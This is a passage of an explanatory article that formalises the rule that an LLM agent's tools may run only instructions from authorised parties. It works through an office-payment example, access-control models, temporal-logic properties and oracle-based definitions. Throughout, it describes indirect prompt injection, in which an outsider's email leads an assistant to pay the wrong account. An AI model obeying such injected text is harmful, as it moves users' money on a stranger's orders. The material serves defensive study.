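# Preventing unauthorised tool execution in LLM agents as a formal security property

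## Agents, tools and the rule in plain terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can describe a bank transfer but cannot make one. An LLM agent is software that connects an LLM to tools such as a mail client, a payment system, a code interpreter or another model. Someone gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by reading files, sending messages or moving money.

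Once software can do those things, it matters whose instructions it follows. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) extended the classic access-control models of computer security to systems of this kind. One of the properties it defined was "No Unauthorised Usage" ("the rule" from here on), which allows a tool to execute an instruction only if the instruction comes from a subject with the authority to give it. A subject is anything that can give instructions, such as a user, a program or a model. The rule is difficult to apply to software whose central component does not reliably separate instructions from the other text it reads.

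### The agent loop

Suppose Dana, who works in a firm's accounts department, asks an LLM office assistant to pay today's invoice from the supplier Northwind. The assistant has three tools. `read_inbox` returns the day's emails. `find_supplier` takes a supplier's name and returns the firm's record of that supplier, including the bank account on file. `pay` takes an account and an amount and sends the money.

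Around the model sits a host program, ordinary software that a developer has written. The host sends the model Dana's request along with descriptions of the three tools. These descriptions are text too: according to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, they go into the system message, the standing instructions at the head of the conversation. The model then produces either prose for Dana or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain, both kinds of output are sequences of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the host distinguishes them by their structure. When it finds a tool call, the host runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Dana's request takes four rounds:

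1. The model outputs `read_inbox()`. The host runs it and adds the day's emails to the conversation. One of them is Northwind's invoice for 1,240 euros.
2. The model outputs `find_supplier("Northwind")`. The host looks up the record and adds it. Call the account on file N.
3. The model outputs `pay(N, 1240)`. The host sends the money and adds the bank's confirmation.
4. The model outputs a sentence telling Dana about the payment. There is no tool call in it, so the loop ends.

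The model never contacts the bank itself. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's equivalent guide for the Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." Host code always runs between the text `pay(N, 1240)` and the transfer. That code can block the transfer, but the developer decides whether it ever does. In the simplest design that Costa and colleagues describe, the host makes every call the model requests. The alternative is to have the host code run each request through a check that the agent can neither bypass nor alter, which security engineers call a reference monitor.

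Anthropic is itself the host for some tools, including web search and code execution. It runs them on its own servers, and the developer usually sees the calls only after they have run. The developer's main decision about those tools is whether to enable them in the first place. Dana's three tools all run on the firm's side.

Developers also decide which arguments the model supplies in a tool call. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already has, and gives the example of a refund tool that takes no parameters because the code supplies the order number. Similarly, the firm could have built a `pay` tool that accepts only a supplier's name and looks up the account itself, so that the model could not specify a different account. Dana's assistant instead has a tool that can pay anyone.

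### Instructions and data in one stream

In each round, the host sends the model the developer's system message, Dana's request, the model's own earlier outputs and the results from the tools. It joins them into a single string, with tags to mark where each part begins and whose it is. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes these tags as markers of privilege as well as origin. The system message outranks the user's, and the model should treat a tool's output as information rather than as instructions.

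Nothing enforces that ranking, however. The tags are more tokens in the same stream, and the model has only learned in training to respond to them in certain ways. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever interpreting the visitor's input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models have no such boundary to enforce, because a model uses all of its input to predict the next token. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever close the gap completely, though this is a forecast that nobody has proved.

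Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to recognise which role tag surrounded a passage. They used identical text under every tag, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag itself. When they applied the classifiers to injected text, the result matched the role that the text imitated, and the real tag had little effect. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the least measured role confusion and 70% of the time in the group with the most. An email that sounds like a user's request can therefore have the effect of one, at least in the models they examined.

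This allows indirect prompt injection, an attack in which an agent obeys text that its task required it only to read. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to write something that the agent will later retrieve. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service and on applications they had built for the purpose. The delivery routes they listed already included emails to personal assistants.

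### The second email

Dana's inbox that day also holds a message from an outsider, saying that Northwind's bank details have changed and that today's 1,240 euros should go to a different account, X. In the first round, `read_inbox` returns this message together with the invoice, and both enter the stream as text. If the model's third output is `pay(X, 1240)`, a host that checks nothing will send the money to the outsider. The call is well formed, uses the same tool and amount as the correct one, and reaches the bank with the same credentials.

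Here the rule forbids `pay` to send money to account X on the outsider's instruction, because the outsider has no authority to instruct it.

Each half of this attack exists in practice. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of over a million emails, aimed at people, that impersonated chief executives and used a forged email thread and a fabricated invoice to press accounts-payable staff to transfer nearly $50,000. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Later that month, the email-security firm Sublime Security published a report on an invoice-fraud campaign that closely resembles Dana's case, with prompt injection aimed at email agents.

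The rule allows the assistant to read the outsider's email and mention it to Dana. It must also allow some outside influence, because the figure of 1,240 euros comes from an outside email too. Northwind has no more authority over the firm's bank account than the outsider has, and its invoice is untrusted input, meaning text that someone without authority over the task could have written. But Dana asked the assistant to pay the invoice, which covers reading the amount from it, and did not ask it to take bank details from anything else that had arrived. A usable version of the rule has to distinguish using a text from obeying it, and much of the technical work on the subject concerns where that boundary should be.

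### Who is asking, whether they may, and whether it is wise

Three judgements about a request are easily confused. Authentication establishes who is making the request. Authorisation determines whether that party may ask for this particular action. The third judgement is whether the action is sensible or harmless, which the rule does not address.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that people often conflate authentication with authorisation, although the two fail in different ways. If the second email really had come from Northwind and the mail server could confirm it, authentication would succeed, but Northwind would still have no right to order payments from the firm's account. Dana's authority also has limits. If the firm lets Dana approve payments of up to 5,000 euros, a request from Dana for 50,000 is authentic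 but unauthorised.

Agents make the confusion worse, because the party that wants an action may be far removed from the party whose credentials carry it out. The bank receives a valid request from the firm's software and cannot know that a stranger's email prompted it. Security engineers have long called such software a confused deputy, meaning a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Surapani and colleagues reach a similar position from access control. They treat a model's decision to call a tool as a proposal, and the surrounding system must still decide whether anyone with the necessary authority backs it. They also point out that an inbox the agent has permission to read can be a source of hostile instructions,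 and that permission gives those instructions no authority.

The four requests below show how the three judgements can differ. Each request would go to `pay`, for an amount within Dana's limit.

| Request | Who is asking | May they ask for it? | Is it wise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana types: pay Northwind's invoice | Dana | Yes | Yes |
| The outsider's email: pay 1,240 euros to account X | A stranger | No | No |
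| Northwind's genuine reminder: pay account N now | Northwind | No | Harmless |
| Dana, taken in by a forged email, types: pay account X | Dana | Yes | No |

The last two rows show that complying with the rule is different from protecting the firm's money. If `pay` acts on Northwind's reminder alone, it breaks the rule even though the money goes to the right place. If Dana falls for a forgery of the kind Microsoft describes and personally asks for the transfer, the tool complies with the rule and the firm loses its money. To guard against the second case, the firm needs other protections, such as phoning the supplier before changing its bank details.

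The rule is less clear about the model's own mistakes. Costa and colleagues observe that models misread users' intentions even when all the data is trustworthy. Suppose the model misreads the invoice and outputs `pay(N, 12400)`. No attacker was involved, but Dana never asked for that amount. Whether this call breaks the rule depends on how one treats the model, which is itself a subject that gives instructions to tools. The plain wording of the rule doesn't settle this.

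### What makes the rule a formal property

So far the rule is a policy in English. It becomes a formal property when someone states it in terms of a mathematical description of the system, precisely enough to prove or disprove that the system satisfies it.

Costa and colleagues describe the agent loop using a datastore *d*, which contains everything that tools can read or change. Dana's datastore contains the inbox, the supplier records and the firm's bank balance. A tool is a function that takes a datastore and some arguments and returns an updated datastore and a text result. The language model is also a function, which takes a conversation and a list of tools and returns either a tool call or a reply. The planner is the part of the host that reads the latest message and chooses the next action, which is to query the model, make a tool call or finish. Running the loop with a particular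 request and initial datastore produces a trace, the sequence of actions that the system takes.

A property can then be a claim about every trace. A proof must cover all of them, including those that begin with an email nobody has thought of yet, but a single bad trace is enough to refute the claim. The simple planner, which makes every call the model requests, has such a trace. The description allows the language model to compute any function, including one that outputs `pay(X, 1240)` whenever the outsider's email is in the conversation. The planner would then make the call and the outsider would get the money. Testing cannot give the same assurance as a proof, because an assistant that withstands a thousand hostile emails could still fail on another.

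The description records what the tools did and in what order, but not whose instruction each call carried out. The rule is about whose instruction it was, so a formal statement of the rule has to include that. The description may also differ from the running software. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the attacker can tamper only with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. If someone steals Dana's password, or the host has a second route to the bank that the description leaves out, a correct proof will not protect the firm.

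Applying the rule to a real agent therefore starts with stating it exactly, first with ranked security levels, as in the 2023 definition, and then for each call in a run, and learning to recognise the cases that break it. The next steps are establishing whose authority a call carries, tracking which inputs shaped it, and checking the call before the tool runs. The last steps are proving that the check is sound and measuring what still gets through.

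## Stating the rule with security levels

Glukhov and colleagues were the first to state the rule formally, in an appendix to a paper on censorship, by which they mean any method a model's provider uses to restrict the text going into or out of the model. They argued that nobody can do this reliably by judging what the text means. In the appendix they instead borrowed an approach from military computer security, in which the designer ranks everything in the system by how much trust it deserves, and the ranks determine who may instruct or change what.

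That was in July 2023. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the version published at a machine-learning conference a year later, keeps the definitions word for word but renumbers them from C.2–C.5 to D.2–D.5. The text below uses the original numbers.

### Subjects, tools and objects

The description starts from a set M of language models and a set U of users, who are outside parties that supply prompts. From these come three larger sets:

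- Subjects: S = M ∪ U, the models and the users.
- Tools: T = M ∪ {t₁, …, tⱼ}, the models again, together with things like a code interpreter or a programming interface to some service.
- Objects: O = {o₁, …, oₗ}, the files that subjects and tools read and change.

A model belongs to both of the first two sets because it takes instructions from Dana and gives instructions to `pay`. The emails and the supplier records are objects.

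A subject has permission to *prompt* tools and objects, *update* objects, and *create* new objects, tools and subjects. Prompting a tool means giving it instructions, and prompting an object means asking for its data. A tool can *execute* instructions from a subject, *access* the data in an object, and *update* an object. Each tool has an output object, where it stores its results.

Reading therefore has two names, depending on whether a tool or a model does it. The paper assumes that an ordinary tool never treats data as instructions. If a supplier record contains the words "pay account X", `find_supplier` returns the words and does nothing else. A model that reads the same record may act on them, so for a model, asking for data can amount to receiving a prompt.

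Every subject, tool and object then gets a security level. The levels are totally ordered, which means that of any two different levels one is always the higher. A model has a single level that covers both of its roles, while a tool's output object may have a lower level than the tool. The four definitions compare these levels:

| Definition | Action | Allowed only if |
|---|---|---|
| C.2, No Unauthorised Usage | Tool *t* executes an instruction received from subject *s* | level(*t*) ≤ level(*s*) |
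| C.3, Simple Security Property | Subject *s* prompts object *o* | level(*s*) ≤ level(*o*) |
| C.3, continued | Subject *s* prompts tool *t* | level(*s*) = level(*t*) |
| C.3, continued | Tool *t* accesses object *o* | level(*t*) ≤ level(*o*) |
| C.4, \* (star) Security Property | Subject or tool *x* updates object *o* | level(*o*) ≤ level(*x*) |
| C.5, Creation Security Property | Subject *s* creates object or tool *y* | level(*y*) ≤ level(*s*) |

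C.2 is the rule itself. The other three protect the integrity of information, and C.2 achieves little without them.

### The models behind the definitions

The best-known model of this kind, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published in 1973, protects military secrets. A subject may read objects at or below its own level and write to objects at or above that level. A program with secret clearance can read a confidential file but cannot copy secret material into it, so information never moves to a lower level.

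Secrecy levels cannot also protect information from tampering. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force by Kenneth Biba, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, and a few critical ones depend on it in an emergency. Everybody should be able to read it, but almost nobody should be able to change it, and no secrecy level gives that result. Biba therefore introduced separate integrity levels and reversed the two restrictions. Under the report's strict integrity policy, a subject may read only at or above its own level and write only at or below it. A third axiom lets a subject invoke, or request service from, only subjects at or below its own level.

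The report contains two other mandatory policies. According to Young's lecture notes, *Modeling Integrity*, only strict integrity had much lasting influence, and it is what people usually mean by "the Biba model".

Glukhov and colleagues argue that their rules reduce to Biba's. If tools count as subjects and plain access replaces prompting, C.3 and C.4 become Biba's rules for reading and writing. They match C.5 to the invocation axiom because no subject in their system can ask to change its level. Information can then only flow downward, so a tool cannot execute an instruction that originated at a lower level than its own.

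The use of C.5 here is odd, because C.5 is about creating things, whereas the invocation axiom is about who may request service from whom. C.2 regulates those requests once tools count as subjects. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion, which follows from C.2, C.3 and C.4 alone.

### Dana's payment at level 2

Dana and the assistant's model are at level 2, along with `pay`, `find_supplier` and the supplier records. The outsider's email and Northwind's invoice are both at level 0, since anyone can write to the firm's inbox. Level 1 can hold the staff calendar and other things that matter less than money.

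Suppose first that the firm enforces only C.2. The model reads both emails, follows the wrong one and outputs `pay(X, 1240)`. The tool has level 2, and the subject that instructed it, the model, also has level 2. C.2 is therefore satisfied, and the money goes to the outsider.

C.2 does not stop the model from acting on the email, even if the model counts as a tool. The rule forbids a tool to execute an instruction from a subject at level 0, but the model fetched this text from an object, and C.2 has no condition on objects. Even if one reads the definition generously and counts the outsider as the sender, the firm cannot enforce the rule at that point, because the model "executes" the email internally, where host code cannot intervene.

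The phrase "received from" is a problem because it refers to the last party to pass the instruction on, while the plain-English rule is about where the instruction came from. Glukhov and colleagues address the origin through C.3 and C.4, which control everything that could have reached the model before it produced its output. Other definitions, covered in the next section, address the origin directly because they are based on what caused a call.

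C.3 bars the level-2 model from prompting a level-0 object, so the model cannot read the outsider's email directly. It cannot read the email through `read_inbox` either. If the tool is at level 2, it may not access level-0 emails. If the tool is at level 0, it may access them, but the model may not prompt it, and C.4 requires its output object to be at level 0 too, so the model cannot read the output.

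C.4 closes the longer routes. Imagine a second model that summarises the inbox into a file, which Dana's assistant reads before it calls `pay`. For every step to be legal, the levels would have to satisfy

level(`pay`) ≤ level(assistant) ≤ level(summary file) ≤ level(summariser) ≤ level(email).

The first inequality comes from C.2, the second from C.3, the third from C.4 and the fourth from C.3. With `pay` at 2 and the email at 0, the chain would require 2 ≤ 0, so at least one step must be illegal, whichever levels the firm gives to the assistant, the file and the summariser. Adding more files and models only adds more links. MITRE proved more generally that, under strict integrity, if any sequence of reads and writes carries information from one object to another, the last object's level is no higher than the first's. The proof is a single application of transitivity and makes no assumption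 about how the subjects in between behave, so they can be gullible or malicious. This suits language models well, since nobody can say in advance which text a model will obey.

The theorem assumes that the levels are assigned correctly. If the firm's mail server labels the outsider's message as level 2, the theorem offers no protection against that message.

### The price

The same inequalities apply to Northwind's invoice. They forbid the model from reading the amount it needs, 1,240 euros, so Dana's task fails in the first round. C.3 and C.4 prevent the text from having any influence, whether the model would use it or obey it. This is stricter than the rule requires and too strict for a useful assistant.

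MITRE acknowledged in its report that strict integrity makes many objects unreadable to a given subject. The report's two other policies each relax the ban on reading, and current proposals for agents include versions of both.

Under the low-water-mark policy, a subject may read anything, but reading an object below its own level lowers it to that object's level: level′(*s*) = min(level(*s*), level(*o*)). Dana's assistant could open the inbox, but it would then drop to level 0 and could no longer instruct `pay`. This is safe, and enough for an agent that only has to summarise, but it blocks the correct call `pay(N, 1240)` as well as the wrong one. The report calls the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a subject can make things it needs inaccessible to itself, and the only remedy is to restart it.

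*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) interprets Biba's model to mean that an LLM that has read untrusted data may not authorise an important action. The only way to raise its level again is endorsement, a deliberate decision by a trusted party to accept the data for some purpose. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a monitor that revokes some of an agent's tools when the agent reads untrusted content, and restores them when it receives a trusted input or starts a fresh session. A stricter variant restores them only in a fresh session. The difference matters because a new message from Dana does not remove the outsider's email from the conversation, and in the paper's attack model the agent may, at any later step, obey any untrusted content it has read in the current session.

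The third policy, which MITRE calls the ring policy, keeps the limits on writing and invoking but leaves reading unrestricted. In Dana's office, this means enforcing C.2 and C.4 and dropping C.3's limit on reading. Subjects then have to check for themselves whether what they read is fit to use, and the report says that someone must verify that their programs do this. That is a reasonable demand for a payroll program written in 1977, but nobody knows how to meet it for a language model. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor further training reliably stopped models from confusing instructions with data.

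So the firm can have an assistant that reads no outside email, one that reads it and cannot pay afterwards, or one that does both and might pay the outsider. Later designs avoid this choice by splitting the work, for instance between a model that reads and a model that acts, or by attaching security levels to individual pieces of data.

### Where the definitions are loose

C.2 lets a tool accept instructions from subjects at its own level "or higher", but C.3 lets a subject prompt only tools at exactly its own level. In a system that enforces both, "or higher" has no effect, so Dana's level-2 model cannot add a reminder to the level-1 calendar.

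Glukhov and colleagues give no reason for the stricter condition, but the 1977 report suggests one. Biba's invocation axiom allows requests to lower subjects on the assumption that the caller receives no reply. An ordinary call, in which the caller waits for a result, consists of two invocations, one in each direction. The first requires the callee's level to be no higher than the caller's and the second requires the reverse, so the two levels must be equal. C.3 is therefore the right condition when the assistant needs an answer from the calendar, while C.2 is enough when it only sends an instruction. A designer could keep both rules by treating the instruction and the reply as separate events.

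Levels that change are a more serious problem. In the paper, users get fixed levels, but many models and tools start at the lowest level and inherit the level of the subject that first prompts them. Taken literally, this already conflicts with C.3, under which Dana at level 2 could never give the first prompt to a model at level 0. Suppose the firm makes an exception for first prompts.

The assistant's model starts at level 0. Overnight it sorts the inbox, which C.3 permits because the emails are also at level 0. In the morning Dana is the first subject to prompt it, and it rises to level 2 with the outsider's email still in its conversation. It outputs `pay(X, 1240)`, and `pay` accepts the instruction because the model is now at the same level. Apart from the exception, every action met the definitions when it happened. The chain of inequalities no longer holds, because the model was at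 level 0 when it read the email and at level 2 when it called `pay`.

The reverse case is just as bad. If `pay` starts at the lowest level and the outsider prompts it first, it inherits level 0, and the rule then allows it to execute the outsider's orders.

*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) illustrates this problem with an imaginary computer called System Z. Whenever a subject requests access to an object, System Z moves every subject and object down to the lowest level and grants the request. Every state satisfies Bell and LaPadula's definition of a secure state, yet everyone can read everything. McLean concluded that a definition of a secure system must restrict the steps between states as well as the states themselves. An integrity version of System Z would put Dana, the outsider, the email and `pay` on one common level whenever a request arrives, so every comparison in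 C.2 to C.5 would succeed.

Bell (1988) rejected the criticism in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replying that it confused a model in the scientist's sense, an abstraction for thinking about a problem, with a model in the sense used in the foundations of mathematics, and that it also contained errors of reasoning. The overnight inbox is a real gap in the 2023 model, whoever was right about the 1973 one.

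One fairly simple repair is to keep levels fixed, as the reduction to Biba does by assuming that subjects cannot ask to change them. Another is to let a subject's level fall but never rise, as in the low-water-mark policy, for which MITRE proved the same guarantee. A firm that wants a model at level 2 should start a new session at that level, with an empty conversation, rather than raise the level of a session that has been reading the mail.

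Totally ordered levels put all authority on a single scale, so they can't separate different kinds of authority at the same level. If Dana may order payments and a colleague in personnel may change salaries, and both tools are at level 2, then each of them may use the other's tool. The levels in Biba's report avoid this by combining a rank with a set of compartments, such as logistics or budget control, so two people can be equally senior without being able to touch each other's work. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026) moves further from a single scale with SEAGENT, a framework that attaches attributes to the parties in an agent system, enforces policies based on those attributes, and tracks interactions between agents and tools in an information flow graph.

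Even with compartments, the four definitions could not express Dana's limit of 5,000 euros. They compare the levels of parties and things and do not depend on a call's arguments, so a request from Dana for 50,000 euros satisfies C.2 just as one for 1,240 euros does.

**The model's own mistakes.** Under the version of the rule with security levels, a misread amount is not a violation, which the English version left unclear. If Dana types the invoice details in by hand and the model adds a zero to the amount, a level-2 subject has still instructed a level-2 tool after reading only level-2 text. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of course notes on Biba, explains that levels cannot prevent such mistakes because a subject can produce bad information without having read any, whereas it can only leak a secret it has read. Integrity therefore always requires some trust in the subject itself,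 which in this case is the language model.

### Exceptions by judging the content

Glukhov and colleagues recognise that their rules are too strict to use alone, so they allow exceptions through censorship. They formally define a censorship mechanism as a function that leaves a string unchanged if it belongs to a set P of permitted strings and otherwise replaces it with a permitted string, such as a refusal. A tool may execute an instruction from a lower-level subject if such a mechanism has ensured that the instruction cannot lead to misuse.

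Such an exception changes the rule as well as loosening it. A filter that checks for harm would let Northwind's genuine reminder through, although the rule forbids a `pay` call based on it.

When instructions are programs, a filter cannot, in general, recognise which ones are harmless. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a given program will ever pay account X. Take any program Q that makes no payments, and add a line after it that pays X. The combined program pays X exactly when Q finishes running, so the checker could decide whether any such Q finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. A filter that judges programs by their behaviour will therefore be wrong about some of them or fail to answer.

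The theorem concerns Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle one can settle the question by running a program until it stops or repeats a state, but 2ⁿ is far too large for this to be practical. Glukhov and colleagues concede that undecidability "does not technically apply" to real machines, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem remains hard. In the 2024 version, they also concede that the theorem shows only that some undecidable cases exist, that attackers may not be able to find or exploit them reliably, and that demanding full verifiability may be "overly conservative".

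Rice's theorem matters even less in Dana's case. `pay(X, 1240)` is a tool name with two values, and a few lines of code can check whether X is on a list of suppliers' accounts. The theorem is relevant when the tool is a code interpreter, or another model that takes open-ended instructions in prose.

The paper also proves an impossibility result for strings of limited length. Suppose a model can apply any reversible scrambling that a user describes, and that the user may know how to undo it. Then any harmless-looking output could be a scrambled forbidden text, so a filter that must treat a text and its scrambled form alike can only allow everything or forbid everything. The argument depends on a recipient that can unscramble the message, such as a human accomplice or a code interpreter with suitable instructions. It does not apply to `pay`, which cannot unscramble anything.

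A related weakness does apply to payments. In an attack called a mosaic prompt, the attacker asks for several permitted pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something forbidden. Similarly, a filter that approves any transfer under 5,000 euros can approve twenty such transfers in a row.

### A fixed list of templates

The proposal is to allow only texts from a short list instead of asking what a text means. A prompt template is a sequence T = (t₁, …, tₙ) in which each token is either an ordinary word piece or a variable that points to content the system stores separately. One example template for summarising email covers a named sender reminding the user to pay a numbered invoice by a due date. It has variables for the sender, invoice number and date, but no place for a bank account.

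A language model can choose which template fits an email. An attacker can fool it into choosing badly, but the model still cannot output anything outside the list of templates. Because the list is finite and written in advance, the designer can test every template on the downstream models and tools. This avoids Rice's theorem because the designer only has to decide whether these few dozen templates are safe, not whether an arbitrary instruction is.

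In Dana's office, a level-0 model would read the inbox and pass on one template for each email. For a payment reminder, the level-2 assistant would receive the matching template with its variables still unfilled. A choice among ten templates carries about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10), so each email would give an outsider roughly 3.3 bits of influence on the assistant, instead of the influence of the whole email. This is a narrow exception to C.3, and the firm has inspected every template that can pass through it.

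The variables need as much care as the templates. If their contents ever reach a model, a "sender's name" can be a sentence telling the assistant to pay account X. In that case, it is too optimistic to claim, as the 2023 paper did, that a designer could validate the templates whatever the variables contained. Glukhov and colleagues tightened the rule in 2024 by also restricting the variables to permitted options and having regular software handle them separately.

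The paper accepts that a system built this way loses much of what makes a language model useful. If the inputs also come from a fixed list and the model always gives the same output for the same input, a lookup table could replace it. That loss may be tolerable for paying invoices. The firm would add a variable for the amount, have ordinary code check that it is a number below Dana's limit, and take the account from the supplier record. The outsider could then no longer redirect the payment to X, but could still send a false reminder in Northwind's name for 4,900 euros. The code would allow the payment because the template is permitted, the supplier is known and the amount is below the limit, so Northwind would receive 4,900 euros on an invoice for 1,240.

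## Stating the rule for each call in a run

Security levels determine who may instruct whom, but not which payments Dana may order. The alternative is to state, for each call that a tool executed during a run, what must have happened earlier for that call to be legitimate.

### An earlier event for every execution

Researchers who check cryptographic protocols have used conditions of this kind since the 1990s. *Automatic Verification of Correspondences for Security Protocols* (Blanchet, 2008) defines a correspondence as a property requiring that if the protocol executes some event, then it must have executed certain other events before. The idea goes back to the "correspondence assertions" in *A semantic model for authentication protocols* (Woo and Lam, 1993). For example, a designer may want to know whether a message that a server accepted as Alice's really came from her. The designer has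 the server record an event when it finishes a run apparently with Alice, and has Alice's program record one when it starts a run with the server. The protocol authenticates Alice if the server's event never occurs without Alice's event before it.

The rule fits this form well. Write issue(*s*, *t*, *i*) for the event in which subject *s* issues instruction *i* for tool *t*, and exec(*t*, *i*) for the event in which *t* executes *i*. Let auth(*s*, *t*, *i*) mean that *s* has the authority to give *t* that instruction. The rule then requires, for every tool *t* and instruction *i*:

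□ ( exec(*t*, *i*) → ∃*s* ◆( issue(*s*, *t*, *i*) ∧ auth(*s*, *t*, *i*) ) )

This is a formula of temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for time. □ means "at every moment of the run" and ◆ means "at some earlier moment". Whenever a tool executes an instruction, a subject with the authority to give that instruction must have issued it for that tool earlier. If `pay` sends money to account X and no authorised subject had asked for that, the run breaks the rule, however many models and files the outsider's instruction passed through before reaching the tool. The formula can also express Dana's limit of 5,000 euros, because auth takes the instruction as one of its arguments.

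Writing the rule as a formula also means deciding when Dana must have the authority, which the English version leaves unclear. With auth inside the ◆, Dana needs it when making the request. If auth were outside, Dana would need it when the tool executes. Suppose the firm withdraws Dana's payment rights at noon. An order typed at eleven and executed at one would be allowed under the first version but not the second. A cautious firm would require the authority at both times.

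*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives 30 properties of agents in temporal logic. Under one of them, a safety property, the host may invoke a sub-task only if the task plan contains it. However, a language model writes that plan, and if the plan includes a transfer to X, the transfer satisfies the property. The correspondence form instead ties the call to a subject, which is what the rule is about.

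How much of the earlier event has to match is a separate choice. *Property Specification*, a chapter in the manual for the protocol-checking program Tamarin, gives templates for four grades of guarantee from *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (Lowe, 1997). The weakest, aliveness, requires only that the other party has run the protocol at some time. Weak agreement also requires that the other party ran it apparently with this party. Non-injective agreement further requires that the two had the expected roles and agreed on the content of the message. In Dana's office, a log showing that Dana signed in this morning would roughly establish aliveness, and a log showing that Dana was using the assistant would establish weak agreement. Only a record of what Dana asked for can establish non-injective agreement, which is the grade the formula above expresses.

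### One order, one payment

The formula still permits replays. Suppose Dana types the exact order "pay 1,240 euros to account N" once. The bank's confirmation is slow, and the model outputs `pay(N, 1240)` a second time. Dana's order came before both transfers, so both satisfy the formula.

Lowe's fourth grade, injective agreement, excludes this by requiring a one-to-one match. In Blanchet's version, if the protocol executes an event *n* times, it must have executed the corresponding earlier event at least *n* times. For the rule, this means the number of times `pay` has executed an instruction must never exceed the number of times an authorised subject had issued it. The first transfer can then be matched to Dana's order, which leaves no order for the second.

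Tamarin expresses the same idea without counting. Each message contains a fresh value, which no other run uses, and no two completed runs may carry the same value. In Dana's office the host could give each order a number *n* and attach it to the resulting call:

□ ( exec(*t*, *i*, *n*) → ∃*s* ◆( issue(*s*, *t*, *i*, *n*) ∧ auth(*s*, *t*, *i*) ) ∧ ¬◆exec(*t*, *i*, *n*) )

The last part requires that the tool has not executed order *n* before. To pay the same sum twice, Dana has to give two orders with different numbers.

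Each guarantee in Tamarin's templates also has an exception for cases where an attacker has obtained the secret key of a party that the analysis assumed to be honest. The equivalent here is a thief with Dana's password. It is better to write such an exception into the formula than to leave it in the surrounding text.

### What a request in prose covers

In a protocol, the message that arrives should be the one someone sent. Dana typed "pay today's invoice from Northwind", and the tool executed `pay(N, 1240)`. Dana never issued `pay(N, 1240)` as an instruction, so the formula, read literally, forbids the correct payment.

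A usable version therefore needs a third ingredient besides the earlier event and the authority. Let *u* be a request in ordinary language, *c* a tool call and *h* the history of the run so far, and let covers(*u*, *c*, *h*) mean that the request, in the light of that history, includes the call:

□ ( exec(*c*) → ∃*s*, *u* ( ◆issue(*s*, *u*) ∧ auth(*s*, *c*) ∧ covers(*u*, *c*, *h*) ) )

The *covers* relation is plain equality in a cryptographic protocol, but for an agent it depends on what Dana meant and what was in the inbox. Most of the difficulty in formalising the rule comes from defining this relation.

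The call alone isn't enough to determine whether it is authorised. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) examines all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two sets of test scenarios for attacks on agents. For each task, a member of the team described a routine situation in which a legitimate user would ask for the same action. For example, one task is to change the recipient of a recurring payment, which a thief would want but a tenant would also do when the landlord changes banks. Because one person made up these situations, they don't show how often such requests occur. But a single plausible case is enough to rule out a definition based only on the call, since it would classify the thief's call and the tenant's call the same way.

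Saying that a call "comes from" Dana's order could mean that the order came before the call or that it caused the call. The correspondence form requires only that the order came before. Suppose Dana's order is waiting in a queue, and a reminder from Northwind prompts the model to send the money. The formula holds because Dana's order exists and covers the payment, even though the reminder caused the call. Of three definitions published in 2026, two depend on what caused a call, and the third depends on whether the call had permission.

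### Two ideal functions

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, an earlier paper by Siu and six colleagues, splits agent security into four properties and states them using "oracle functions", idealised functions that always return the right answer. The property closest to the rule is called "authorized instruction following" in the conference listing and "source authorization" in the full version of March 2026.

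The rule for each call uses two functions. The first, *I*, takes the action, the model, the agent's memory, the user's prompt and the run so far, and returns the inputs that acted as instructions for that action. The second, *L*, returns the sources of each of those inputs. A violation occurs if *L* returns any source outside S, the current set of authenticated sources. For example, if the model outputs `pay(X, 1240)` because it followed instructions in an outsider's email, *I* returns the email and *L* returns the outsider, who is not in S, so the call is a violation.

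Nobody can compute *I* for a real language model. According to the framework, this is an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and existing methods are coarse approximations. A definition can specify the correct answer before anyone knows how to find it, but it must give consistent answers, and the March version has a problem with consistency.

It combines the four properties into a single formula. An action *a* is secure exactly when all of these hold:

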